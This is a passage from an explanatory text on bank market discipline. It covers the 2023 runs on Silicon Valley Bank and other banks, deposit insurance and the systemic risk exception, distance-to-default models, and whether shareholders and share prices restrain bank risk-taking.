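Uninsured depositors may still react late. In *Failing Banks*, Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner assembled accounts for most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Before failing, banks typically had growing losses on their assets and relied increasingly on expensive funding. Simple ratios from published accounts predicted failure well, including failures that involved a run. Recoveries on failed banks' assets were so low that most of the banks were probably insolvent whether or not depositors ran. These findings count against the view that panics commonly destroy sound banks. They also pose a problem for the view that depositors discipline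 banks, because depositors who had read the same accounts could have acted much sooner, while managers still had time to change course.

A study limited to failures misses sound banks that survived a run. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have since used old newspapers to identify runs between 1863 and 1934, whether or not the bank failed. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* that they examined more than 3,000 runs and found that weak finances predicted which runs ended in failure better than depositor panic did.

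### The runs of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. Those funds raised large sums in 2020 and 2021, and SVB's deposits grew from about $62 billion to $189 billion in two years. The bank put much of the money into long-dated mortgage bonds when yields were low. The bonds lost value when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4% during 2022.

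SVB classed about $91 billion of its bonds as "held to maturity", an accounting category that lets a bank leave market losses out of its capital. The bonds' average duration was about six years, so each rise of one percentage point in market yields cut their value by roughly $5.5 billion. By the end of 2022 the unrecorded loss was about $15 billion, nearly as much as SVB's equity of about $16 billion. SVB disclosed both figures in its published accounts, and its September accounts had shown much the same.

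Venture funding had dried up by then, and start-ups were drawing down their deposits. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise new equity. The same day Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, said it would wind itself down. SVB's customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of its deposits, and by Friday morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. Regulators closed SVB that day.

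On Sunday they closed Signature Bank in New York, which also had many crypto customers, and promised to cover every deposit at both banks. First Republic, a San Francisco bank with wealthy customers, received $30 billion in deposits from eleven large banks and lasted until May 1, when regulators closed it and sold it to JPMorgan Chase.

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* attributes the speed of the 2023 runs more to close connections among depositors than to technology such as smartphones. It finds little sign that technology had held depositors back in 1984 or 2008. In 2023, SVB's customers shared venture capital backers and coordinated their withdrawals. Many customers of Signature and Silvergate were crypto firms that used the banks to pay one another in real time.

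### Which banks depositors ran from

Depositors ran from many more banks than the few that failed. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) identifies these runs using confidential records of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. A depositor who leaves nearly always sends the money to another bank, so a run shows up as an unusually large net outflow. The paper covers the 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments on an average day, and counts a run when a bank's net outflow between March 9 and March 14 exceeded five standard deviations of its normal flows.

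By that test 22 banks suffered runs, about one in 30. Some lost 10% of their assets in a single day. The value of outgoing payments rose much more than their number, which points to a few very large depositors. Activity was almost normal in the system that carries payrolls, bills and other small payments, so households seem to have kept their deposits where they were. The data cannot rule out that they would have started withdrawing later if the government had not stepped in.

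Cipriani and colleagues found support for both theories of runs. Banks with less capital, and banks with more uninsured deposits in fewer hands, were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks with worse figures did not suffer one. Having publicly traded shares was a strong predictor, although four of the 22 banks that suffered runs had none. Depositors can all see a falling share price at once and expect others to see it too, so it can lead them to run together even if it reveals little about the bank. Outflows on Friday were also concentrated in the hours after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. The June 2026 revision of the study keeps the count of 22 and again finds that both solvency and coordination through public signals played a role.

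The largest US banks may have known more than others, because they received most of the money withdrawn in the runs and could see which banks were losing it. On Monday, March 13, they reduced their own payments only to banks suffering runs. This looks like informed monitoring, but of runs that had already begun.

Size also affected where the money went. According to the Richmond Fed, banks with less than $250 billion in assets were much more likely to suffer a run. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024), in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023*, found that large banks' deposits grew faster in the weeks of greatest stress, even though these banks did not raise their rates. The gap remained after they accounted for unrealized losses and reliance on uninsured deposits. Uninsured money in particular went to global systemically important banks, which international regulators consider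 large and connected enough to need extra capital. The flows alone don't show whether depositors wanted those banks' capital and supervision or the rescue they expected the banks to get.

### Who ran

Payment records do not identify the customer behind a transfer. In May 2026 the FDIC (2026) released *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, a staff study that follows individual accounts at SVB, Signature and First Republic day by day. Its "top depositors" are the largest 0.5% at each bank. The trade publications American Banker and Banking Dive report these figures from it:

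| | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 76% | 74% |
| Share of deposits held by top depositors | 39% | 62% | 50% |
| Balance needed to count as a top depositor | $49 million | $16 million | $6 million |
| Share of top depositors that ran | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Deposits lost, March 9–14 | 50% | 50% | 47% |

Most of the outflow at each bank occurred within three business days. Customers with more than three-quarters of their money uninsured were far more likely to leave than others. Long-standing customers were somewhat less likely to run, as in India, but this mattered much less than being uninsured or being a very large customer. Fully insured retail customers mostly stayed, and at SVB their balances rose.

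Lack of insurance does not fully explain which depositors ran. At SVB and Signature, the largest depositors were more likely to run than smaller ones with a similar share of uninsured money. Some firms even emptied accounts that were probably insured, such as mortgage companies' escrow accounts, where coverage passes through to each homeowner. A treasurer with payments due on Monday may not want to depend on an insurer's paperwork, even if the guarantee is sound. Raising the insurance limit would therefore not have kept all of this money in the banks.

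The study covers three banks that failed, so it cannot show whether large depositors behaved differently at banks that survived. The payments data suggest that they also ran from several surviving banks.

### Was this discipline?

The depositors who fled SVB had found a real problem, which is a kind of monitoring, but they acted only after several years in which depositors had let the bank triple in size. Because 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, its managers had about as much reason to fear withdrawals as any large bank's managers could have. If the threat of withdrawal makes bankers careful, it should have made SVB's managers careful during those years.

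The threat of a run by uninsured depositors did not restrain Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that SVB had removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, and had changed the assumptions in its risk model when the results looked bad. Other banks also made their losses harder to see. João Granja found that riskier banks and those with more uninsured deposits had moved more of their securities into the held-to-maturity category in 2021 and 2022. These banks may have responded to the possibility of a run by protecting their reported capital rather than reducing their risk.

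Depositors waited so long because they had little to gain from watching the bank closely. Suppose a start-up has $10 million at a bank with a 1% chance of failing within the year, and uninsured depositors would lose a tenth of their money. The expected loss is just under $10,000 a year, and hiring someone to study the bank's bond portfolio could easily cost more. If news then raises the chance of failure this week to 50%, the expected loss jumps to almost $500,000, and the firm might also miss its payroll while the FDIC sorts out the claims. Moving the money costs almost nothing. A sensible treasurer can therefore ignore the bank for years and then leave within the hour, without ever putting on it the gradual pressure that regulators hope for.

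Loan terms also limited some customers' freedom to move deposits that were payable on demand. White & Case, a law firm, reproduces loan agreements that required SVB's borrowers to keep substantially all of their operating accounts at the bank. A start-up with such a loan could have broken its terms by spreading its cash across several banks.

Briana Chang, Ing-Haw Cheng and Harrison Hong found that before 2023, banks with more uninsured deposits were more profitable and had higher market valuations, better-paid executives and riskier shares. In their model, banks that are good at taking risk attract more uninsured money. Depositors are attentive and well informed, and a sudden collapse is an occasional result of a strategy that is usually profitable. This could explain how SVB grew, but it gives little support to the idea that depositors restrain risk-taking, because if large depositors seek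 out skilled risk-takers, their money helps riskier banks expand.

Depositors also left alone banks with worse figures than SVB's. Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated that about a tenth of US banks had larger unrecognized losses than SVB, and that about a tenth had less capital. But only about 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured deposits relative to their assets. This fits the coordination theory well, because a bank with insured depositors can carry a large unrecognized loss for a long time, while a smaller loss may bring down a bank whose depositors are uninsured.

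Kelly and Rose (2025) doubt that unrealized losses and uninsured deposits are the right figures to use. They emphasize the risk in the banks' business models, and want supervisors to watch those models and the institutions that supply the deposits. A bank for start-ups loses deposits when venture funding falls sharply, and its customers know about that before any analyst does. On this view, some of the banks with worse figures were safer, and depositors were better at telling risky banks from safe ones than the payments study suggests.

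Business models probably explain part of why depositors ran first on SVB, Signature and Silvergate. They do less to explain why publicly traded banks suffered more runs than private banks with similar financial statements. SVB's business model had been visible for years, so even if depositors were good at telling riskier banks from safer ones in March 2023, that would not mean they had restrained SVB's risk-taking earlier.

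The best argument that uninsured depositors do restrain risky banks is that successful deterrence cannot be observed. Perhaps few banks copied SVB because their managers feared this kind of run. No study of March 2023 can exclude that, because it would require knowing what those banks would have done with safer funding. But ordinary banks also hold fewer uninsured deposits because most of their customers do not have $250,000 to deposit.

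### How surviving banks replaced the money

The banks that survived the runs had just learned how much nervous depositors can cost them, so they should have been the most likely to change their behavior.

The banks first responded by borrowing. According to Cipriani and colleagues, every bank that suffered a run borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored cooperatives that lend to their member banks against collateral. Some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve, including from a new program created that weekend. Most borrowed more than they had lost in deposits. They did not reduce their holdings of the securities that had worried depositors, because selling at a loss would have used up capital.

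The banks that survived the run then raised their deposit rates, and by the end of June 2023 the average survivor had made up its lost deposits relative to other banks. Cipriani and colleagues add in their 2026 revision that these banks eventually replaced uninsured deposits with insured ones, at higher rates. The run punished the banks by raising their funding costs, but it also shifted more of the risk to the FDIC and left the banks with more depositors who had no reason to monitor them.

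Deposits shifted in the same direction across the industry. PYMNTS's *Is Fed and FDIC Data on Dropping Bank Deposits a Blip* reports, using FDIC figures, that uninsured deposits at US banks fell by $663.3 billion, or 8.3%, in the first quarter of 2023, while insured deposits rose by $255 billion.

Banks were replacing uninsured deposits with insured ones long before 2023. Martin, Puri and Ufier found in daily account data from a failing bank that uninsured depositors left after bad news from regulators. As failure approached, the bank raised its rates on term deposits and attracted enough insured money to offset most of the outflow. They found the same pattern in a large sample of banks that faced regulatory action. Meyer had cited similar evidence in 1999. As long as insured savers will lend to any bank that pays slightly higher rates, uninsured depositors can make a weak bank's funding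 more expensive, but they can cut it off only if they all leave within days.

### The systemic risk exception

Uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature lost nothing because officials invoked the systemic risk exception to the 1991 rule that the FDIC must handle a bank failure in the cheapest way. Without the exception, the FDIC can pay uninsured depositors in full only if that is the cheapest option.

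The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) sets out the procedure. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the cheapest resolution would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the FDIC's action would reduce that harm. The FDIC must recover any loss from the banking industry.

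Officials have used the exception six times, five of them in the crisis of 2008–09. Those five included guarantees on assets at Citigroup and a program that guaranteed new bank debt. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over, so officials can no longer use it for a program open to healthy banks.

The latest estimate of the loss from protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature is $16.7 billion, down from the FDIC's March 2024 estimate of $19.2 billion. The figure could still change. *Special Assessment Collection*, a rule the FDIC adopted in December 2025, notes that SVB's former parent company is suing for a $1.71 billion deposit, and the estimate assumes that the parent will win.

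The loss was roughly 7% of the about $231 billion in uninsured deposits that SVB and Signature held at the end of 2022. Depositors who had not yet withdrawn when the banks closed would have lost a larger share, because those who ran had already been paid in full. Most of the money was still never in danger, but delay was a more pressing threat because thousands of firms had their payroll cash in a closed bank.

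The FDIC recovered the money from banking organizations with more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits, of which 110 remain after mergers. Over eight quarters, they paid a total of about 26.5 basis points on uninsured deposits above that threshold. A bank with $105 billion in uninsured deposits would have paid about $265 million. The charge depended on a bank's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, and the rate did not vary with how much risk the bank took.

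The Congressional Research Service presents arguments for and against the view that the guarantee was necessary. Covering the deposits may have stopped a wider run that would have closed other banks. The argument against is that two mid-sized banks posed little danger by themselves, few people had thought either was too big to fail, and officials with broad powers may act before they need to. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warns that protecting all deposits can weaken the incentive of banks and depositors to manage risk, because they may expect the same protection again.

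Depositors did not at first take the guarantee as a promise to everyone. It was announced on Sunday evening, and on Monday 19 banks suffered runs. Withdrawals continued throughout that day, so they were not just orders that customers had placed over the weekend. The guarantee named only SVB and Signature, and customers of other banks could not be sure that their deposits would get the same protection. Bondholders and shareholders of the two banks got none, so bondholders of other banks still have a reason to monitor them.

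Over a longer period, depositors seem to have become comfortable again. Uninsured deposits rose from 41% of US deposits in early 2023 to 43.2% in early 2026, according to IntraFi's *Research Brief*, which cites FDIC data. IntraFi sells services that help banks insure large balances, so it has an interest in the subject. The share may have risen because depositors trust that they would be rescued, or because companies hold more cash.

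Recent failures have given depositors further reason not to worry about their banks' risk. In November 2026 regulators closed United Fidelity, an Indiana bank with $5.9 billion in assets. *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* (Percival, 2026) reports that First Citizens Bank took over United Fidelity's deposits, except certain brokered ones, and that customers would keep all their money. The FDIC expects to lose $1.83 billion, nearly a third of the bank's assets. When a buyer takes on all of a failed bank's ordinary deposits, its uninsured depositors lose nothing on them, even if regulators have not declared a systemic risk.

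The law has changed little since 2023. The insurance limit is still $250,000, and the exception remains available for banks in FDIC receivership. When officials invoke the exception, a 2026 law requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on how it supervised the bank. The law also broadens the GAO's review.

Congress has also made it easier to insure large balances. In a reciprocal deposit arrangement, a bank divides a customer's money among many other banks in amounts below the insurance limit and receives similar deposits in return. This keeps the whole balance insured while the customer deals with only one bank. The Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC updates rules on reciprocal deposits* (2026) explains that a housing law enacted in July 2026 lets banks hold more of these deposits before regulators treat them as brokered, a category that regulators restrict at weak banks.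 Wider use of the arrangement would make runs less likely and leave fewer depositors with a reason to care how their bank is managed.

Some community banks want private insurance for balances above the federal limit. *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) describes a new consortium that plans to provide it. A private insurer would have its own money at stake and could examine a bank far more closely than a start-up's treasurer would. Skeptics point out that private funds insuring savings institutions in Ohio and Maryland collapsed in 1985, after depositors ran on those institutions.

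## Do share prices warn of bank risk, and do shareholders want less of it?

Shareholders lose money before any of a bank's lenders do, and they can sell within seconds, so share prices should react quickly to bad news. But shareholders also keep the gains when a risky bet pays off, so they may watch a bank closely and still not want it to be safer. A share price could therefore help a supervisor judge a bank's condition even if the bank's shareholders would vote for more risk.

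The share price can also mislead when a bank is close to default. Shareholders then have little left to lose, and a gamble gives them some chance of a recovery, so the price may rise because the bank has become riskier. Krainer and Lopez (2008), in *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring*, warn that a supervisor could mistake this rise for an improvement in the bank's condition. One remedy is to combine the share price with its volatility and the size of the bank's debts.

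### How to compute distance to default

The economist Robert Merton proposed in 1974 that a company's shares are like a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. When the company's debts fall due, shareholders can "buy" its assets by repaying the creditors. If the assets are worth less than the debts, shareholders default and the creditors take the assets.

Suppose all the debts, D, are due in one year. Call the market value of the assets V and their annual volatility σ. With interest rates and expected growth set to zero for simplicity, the option-pricing formula gives two equations:

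value of shares = V × N(d₁) − D × N(d₂)

volatility of shares × value of shares = N(d₁) × σ × V

Here d₂ = [ln(V/D) − σ²/2] / σ, d₁ = d₂ + σ, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Most loans do not trade, so nobody can observe V or σ directly. An analyst can instead solve the two equations for them, using the shares' market value and estimated volatility. The distance to default is d₂, the number of standard deviations by which the assets exceed the debts, and the implied chance of default is N(−d₂).

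For a bank that owes 95, the results might look like this:

| | Calm market | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares | 10 | 6 |
| Volatility of shares | 25% | 50% |
| Implied value of assets | 105 | 101 |
| Implied volatility of assets | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Distance to default | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Implied chance of default within a year | 0.001% | 2.3% |

The bank's assets have lost only about 4% of their value, but its distance to default has halved because its cushion is smaller and its assets are more volatile.

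### Why banks look too safe in good times

Merton's model assumes that a company's assets have unlimited upside and constant volatility. But a bank mostly owns loans, and borrowers never repay more than they owe. *Bank Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default* (Nagel and Purnanandam, 2019) shows why this matters with a simple case, given in the following table with amounts multiplied by 100. Borrowers owe the bank 80, secured by their own assets, and the bank owes its creditors 60.

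| Value of borrowers' assets | Bank collects | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

While borrowers' assets are worth far more than the 80 they owe, the bank loses nothing even if those assets fall a lot in value. Its share price therefore moves little, and an analyst using Merton's model concludes that the bank's assets are safe and will stay safe. Once the borrowers' assets are worth less than 80, the bank's shareholders bear all of any further fall until they have nothing left. A housing boom also protects the bank for less time than it seems to, because the bank replaces repaid mortgages with new ones made against the higher prices.

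Nagel and Purnanandam fitted Merton's model and their own version to the same share price data for US banks from 1987 to 2016. For the average bank in 2006, Merton's model implied a default probability of roughly 5% over five years, and theirs implied about three times as much. Both figures are "risk-neutral" probabilities, which include the extra compensation investors want for bearing risk. The implied credit spread was about 5 basis points a year in Merton's model and nearly 40 in theirs. Once the crisis began, the two models gave similar estimates. Their version was also considerably better at predicting which banks later defaulted.

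Some of the apparent complacency before 2008 may therefore have come from how analysts interpreted share prices rather than from the prices themselves. But a spread of 40 basis points was not much of a warning. The revised model also leaves out interest-rate risk and sudden withdrawals, the two problems that brought down SVB. *Real time risk dynamics in the financial sector* (Corvino, Maglione and Palazzo, 2026) starts from the same criticism of Merton's model and estimates a new one for US financial firms.

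### Do share prices improve supervisors' forecasts?

Krainer and Lopez tested whether share prices could have helped the Federal Reserve predict its examiners' ratings. The Fed inspected each bank holding company about once a year and rated it from 1 to 5, the same scale used for banks. The basic forecasting model used the company's accounts, its previous rating and its main bank's rating. An extended model added the return on the company's shares in the quarter before the new rating, split into the part explained by general market movements and the part specific to the company.

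In 1,291 ratings of 363 listed companies between 1990 and 1998, higher returns of both kinds were associated with better ratings. As a harder test, Krainer and Lopez repeatedly re-estimated the models on four quarters of data at a time and forecast the results of 2,878 later inspections, 331 of which ended in a downgrade.

| Warnings of a downgrade | Basic model | With share returns |
|---|---|---|
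| Four quarters ahead: number of warnings | 31 | 38 |
| Four quarters ahead: proportion correct | 68% | 55% |
| One quarter ahead: number of warnings | 45 | 65 |
| One quarter ahead: proportion correct | 91% | 83% |

Only 12% of all inspections ended in a downgrade, so a warning from either model was worth taking seriously. Adding share returns produced more warnings, but more of them were false, and overall accuracy did not improve. Krainer and Lopez (2004) had reached the same conclusion in *Incorporating Equity Market Information into Supervisory Monitoring Models*, using measures that included default probabilities derived from share prices.

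Share prices may still be worth using because the two models predicted different downgrades. According to the 2008 study, a supervisor who acted on warnings from either model would have correctly anticipated 24% to 28% more downgrades, depending on the forecast horizon. That is probably worth the extra false alarms, since checking one takes some staff time, while missing a downgrade may lead to a bank failure. The improvement is from a low base, though, since each model on its own missed more than four-fifths of the downgrades even one quarter ahead.

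Share returns were least informative for the tenth of companies closest to default, where their link to ratings was no longer statistically significant. Bond spreads were informative only for that tenth. This fits the theory, because shareholders of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, while its bondholders still have a lot to lose. However, the weakening of the share signal was small enough to be due to chance. Krainer and Lopez also checked the five largest companies separately. Their bond prices seemed much less useful than other companies' for explaining ratings, but their share prices were just as useful. This may be because investors expected a rescue to protect bondholders but not shareholders, though the estimate for bonds was imprecise.

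All of this assumes that examiners' ratings are correct, but examiners can be wrong. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) instead compared how well supervisors and markets predicted large banking companies' later performance, on measures such as problem loans and profits. Supervisors' assessments were generally less accurate than either share or bond indicators, unless they came from a recent on-site inspection. Supervisors and credit rating agencies each had information that would have helped the other, but supervisors' assessments had little connection with share prices. Berger and his co-authors think this may be partly because supervisors and rating agencies worry mainly about default, while shareholders also care about how much a bank might earn.

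Evidence on whether share prices predict actual bank failures is more mixed. Krainer and Lopez, in *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?*, cite two 2001 studies in which share price data improved models of US bank failure. They also cite research on the 1997 East Asian crisis, in which share prices added nothing to balance sheet data for predicting which banks would get into trouble, although share prices moved faster than credit ratings.

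### What shareholders had noticed before March 2023

SVB's collapse allows a more specific test, because the main sources of the danger were visible in banks' published accounts. Seay and Kimble (2025), in *Pricing Tail Risks*, studied 297 listed US banks. They left out banks that failed, wound down or bought failed banks, as well as the eight US global systemically important banks. They measured each bank's return relative to an index of regional bank shares, so their results concern how investors distinguished between banks.

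They looked at two weaknesses, above-average reliance on uninsured deposits and high leverage once unrecorded losses were counted. They defined a bank as highly leveraged if subtracting the fall in market value of all its loans and securities left its capital below 7% of risk-weighted assets. Each weakness is much worse in combination with the other, because hidden losses matter most when depositors may leave. Investors who understood this should have marked down a bank with both weaknesses by more than the sum of the discounts for each one alone.

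Seay and Kimble also measured the share of its uninsured deposits and short-term borrowing that each bank could repay from cash and from securities it could sell without breaching its capital requirement. SVB could have covered 22%, and First Republic 6%. The table compares the quarter of banks with the lowest coverage, all below 33%, with the rest. Effects are in percentage points of return, after controls for size, profitability, returns in 2022 and exposure to venture capital and crypto. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects at the 10% level.

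| | March 3–8 | March 8–10 | March 10–May 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average uninsured deposits | −0.6* | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Capital below 7% after all losses | −0.6* | +0.7 | −5.5* |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.4 | −1.2* | +0.3 |
| Lowest coverage of possible withdrawals | −0.2 | −1.2* | −4.7* |

Before SVB's announcement on the evening of March 8, investors were already marking down bank shares for each weakness separately, but not for the combination. As SVB failed over the next two days, they began marking them down for the combination and for poor coverage. Ties to crypto and weak venture capital revenue also hurt banks' shares in those two days, but these effects faded after the Federal Reserve announced its emergency lending program. From then until the end of May, investors focused on thin capital, poor coverage and a limited ability to borrow.

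The evidence that investors overlooked the combination is suggestive but not strong. The period before the run lasts less than a week, and the separate discounts are small and both significant only at the 10% level with all the controls included. The estimate of the extra effect is also imprecise. Seay and Kimble can rule out a large further discount for the combination in those days, but not one of about 0.4 points.

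*Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run* (Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer, 2023) compares the returns of 224 banks with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from February 2022 to January 2023. In its fullest estimate, a bank whose share of uninsured deposits was one standard deviation (18 percentage points) higher returned about 4 points less over the year, and one with a standard deviation more cash returned about 5 points more. Unrecorded losses on held-to-maturity bonds were not significantly related to returns over that year, but between February 1 and March 17, 2023, a one-standard-deviation increase in those losses went with returns 4 points lower.

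Banks whose shares did badly in 2022 also tended to do badly in March 2023. So shareholders, unlike most uninsured depositors, had distinguished between banks well beforehand, partly by the characteristics that later mattered in the run.

Both studies find that investors had priced uninsured deposits, but they disagree about whether investors had priced losses. Seay and Kimble counted losses on loans and all securities, and looked for banks that those losses would leave short of capital. Choi and colleagues counted only losses on held-to-maturity bonds, and more than half of their banks had almost none. Seay and Kimble's broader measure is a better guide to solvency, but their result on losses comes from a few days in March and is only marginally significant, so the evidence that shareholders had priced hidden losses before the run is weak.

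Choi and colleagues suggest that as long as depositors seemed calm, shareholders had little reason to worry about losses that would matter only if depositors fled. This was not necessarily a mistake. If investors correctly saw a 2% chance of a run that would wipe out a bank's shareholders, the share price should have been only about 2% lower, a discount that ordinary differences between banks' returns could easily hide. Supervisors can therefore get almost no warning of an unlikely disaster from share prices, even when those prices are right on average.

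Seay and Kimble also identified the 25% of banks whose reciprocal deposits, which keep large balances insured, grew fastest between the first and second quarters of 2023. A bank whose shares had done one standard deviation worse than others' between March 8 and March 31 had about 50% higher odds of being in this group. They describe this as feedback from share prices to how banks managed their balance sheets.

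The finding is consistent with share prices influencing managers, but does not establish that they did. Nervous depositors could have pushed down a bank's share price and also asked for full insurance, and managers would then have made the same change without looking at the price. The change also did more to calm depositors than to reduce the bank's losses.

### When shareholders prefer more risk

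If shares are an option on a bank's assets, greater volatility usually makes the shares more valuable. *Corporate Governance of Financial Institutions* (Mehran and Mollineaux, 2012) argues that deposit insurance and bailouts strengthen shareholders' preference for risk, because investors keep the extra profit while the public bears much of the cost of failure.

The main force in the other direction is franchise value, the value of the future profits a bank will earn if it survives. These profits may come from loyal depositors who accept low interest rates, or from facing little competition in its home market. Shareholders lose them if the bank fails, even if its assets turn out to cover most of its debts.

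In the earlier example of a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12, shareholders gained 2.5 on average. Suppose the bank also has a franchise, worth 8 in future profits, that disappears if it fails. The gamble now also costs shareholders an average of 4 in lost franchise value, leaving them 1.5 worse off on average, so they will turn it down. If the franchise is worth less than 5, they will take the gamble. The same shareholders can therefore reject a gamble while their industry is profitable but accept it once the industry declines.

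Michael Keeley (1990) found this pattern among large US bank holding companies. Those with more valuable franchises, measured by the ratio of their assets' market value to book value, held more capital and paid lower rates on large uninsured certificates of deposit. He argued that growing competition had reduced franchise values and so contributed to the rise in bank failures in the 1980s. Mehran and Mollineaux give a later example of competitive pressure. Credit scores made banks better at screening borrowers but also helped other lenders compete, which cut banks' profit margins and may have made banks less stable.

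Regulation can also reduce franchise value. VoxEU's *Bank governance and regulation* points out that restrictions on banks' activities can make a bank less valuable to its owners, which increases their appetite for risk relative to its managers'. Managers often have more to lose from a failure than diversified shareholders, since much of their wealth and reputation may be tied to one bank.

### Do banks with powerful shareholders take more risk?

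If shareholders want more risk than managers do, banks should be riskier where shareholders have more control. An owner with a large stake has reason and power to press managers, while small shareholders have little of either. Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, therefore compared the size of the largest owner's stake with bank risk at about 250 banks in more than 40 countries. They measured risk by how many standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall to use up its capital.

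Laeven and Levine found that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power relative to managers. The same regulation could be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another, depending on ownership. The link between shareholder power and risk may arise only because large investors choose riskier banks, or because banks with large owners are more common in countries where banking is riskier anyway. They tried to adjust for these possibilities statistically, but a comparison across so many countries cannot rule them out entirely.

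Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012) compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008, during the financial crisis. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse than other banks, even though, by the usual standards of corporate governance, a board that answers to shareholders should run a company better. Banks that had entered the crisis with lower leverage did better.

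Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) asked the same question about the chief executives of nearly 100 US banks. Shares and options are supposed to make executives act in shareholders' interests. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found some evidence that banks did worse in the crisis if their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and no evidence that they did better. Larger cash bonuses and option awards did not predict worse results, contrary to a popular explanation of the crisis.

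### Appetite for risk or bad judgment?

Poor returns in a crisis do not prove that anyone wanted to take risks. The boards that served shareholders most faithfully may have bought mortgage securities because they looked safe and profitable, and then been unlucky or wrong.

The chief executives' own shareholdings support this reading. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that the executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost at least $30 million each on average, with a median loss of more than $5 million. People who expected a collapse would have sold. But this evidence cannot show that the executives thought their banks were safe, because someone who knowingly accepted a small chance of ruin for a good chance of large profits would also have kept the shares.

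Not every executive ended up worse off. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) found that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They lost a great deal when the two investment banks collapsed in 2008, but they had already been paid well during years of high profits.

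Risk measured before the crisis is better than crisis returns for distinguishing banks that wanted more risk from banks that misjudged it. Beltratti and Stulz offer little evidence that shareholder-friendly boards sought more risk. They report that banks with such boards were not less risky before the crisis. This counts against the hope that shareholder control makes banks safer, but it is much weaker than finding that those banks were riskier. Their result on returns could mean that these boards made the same mistake as other boards, on a larger scale.

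Laeven and Levine's result is harder to explain as bad luck, because they used data from well before the crisis and measured how thin a bank's cushion against losses was relative to the usual variation in its profits. Anthony Saunders, Elizabeth Strock and Nickolaos Travlos (1990) had found a similar pattern in the United States. From 1979 to 1982, when deregulation gave banks more freedom to take risks, banks whose managers owned a large share of the stock took significantly more risk than banks whose managers owned little.

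The theory and this evidence together make it more likely than not that bank shareholders often prefer more risk than creditors or the public would choose, at least where franchise value is low and deposit insurance is cheap. Many shareholders probably misjudged the risks that ruined their banks in 2008, so they may not have wanted those particular risks. But regulators should not expect to make a bank safer by giving shareholders more votes or tying executives' pay more closely to the share price.

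## Do banks take less risk when markets signal concern?

A falling share or bond price restrains a bank only if its managers respond by making the bank safer. Researchers have studied this response far less than the prices themselves, partly because it is hard to observe.

### Why influence is hard to detect

Suppose a bank's property loans start to go bad. Its share price falls, and over the next year its managers cut the dividend and lend more cautiously. The lower share price may have prompted them. But they probably knew about the loans before investors did, and might have done the same even if the bank had no traded shares. Examiners who had read the loan files may also have told them to. The bank's accounts and share price would look the same in all three cases, so they can't show why the managers acted.

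A researcher can also miss influence that exists. If managers avoid a risky investment because they expect bondholders to punish it, the bond's price never falls and the researcher has no response to measure. The economist Raghuram Rajan raised this problem in a comment on Bliss and Flannery's study, which found little influence. He asked whether such a result means that market discipline does not work or that it works too well.

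Rajan also warned against assuming that bigger price falls should lead to bigger responses from managers. Share prices fall less when investors expect managers to fix the problem, so the largest falls may be followed by the least action, even if most managers pay attention to investors.

### What managers did after prices fell

Bliss and Flannery followed 107 US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1997. Each quarter, they compared the return on a company's shares with the stock market's return, and the return on its bonds with that of bonds of similar rating and maturity. They tested whether these relative returns predicted 18 measures of managers' actions up to three quarters later. Most measured actions that affect leverage, such as issuing shares or subordinated debt, changing the dividend, or expanding total assets. The others were the proportion of assets held in securities, the number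 of employees, and the bank's reliance on uninsured funding. The equations also included profits, bad loans and other accounting figures, to allow for news that both managers and investors had.

Predicting an action was not enough, because managers might respond to a falling price by doing something investors dislike. Bliss and Flannery therefore also measured how prices moved when managers took an action that past data had not predicted. They combined the two results as follows.

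| When managers unexpectedly take the action | Managers do more of it after prices fall | Managers do less of it after prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| The security's price rises | Beneficial influence | Perverse influence |
| The security's price falls | Perverse influence | Beneficial influence |

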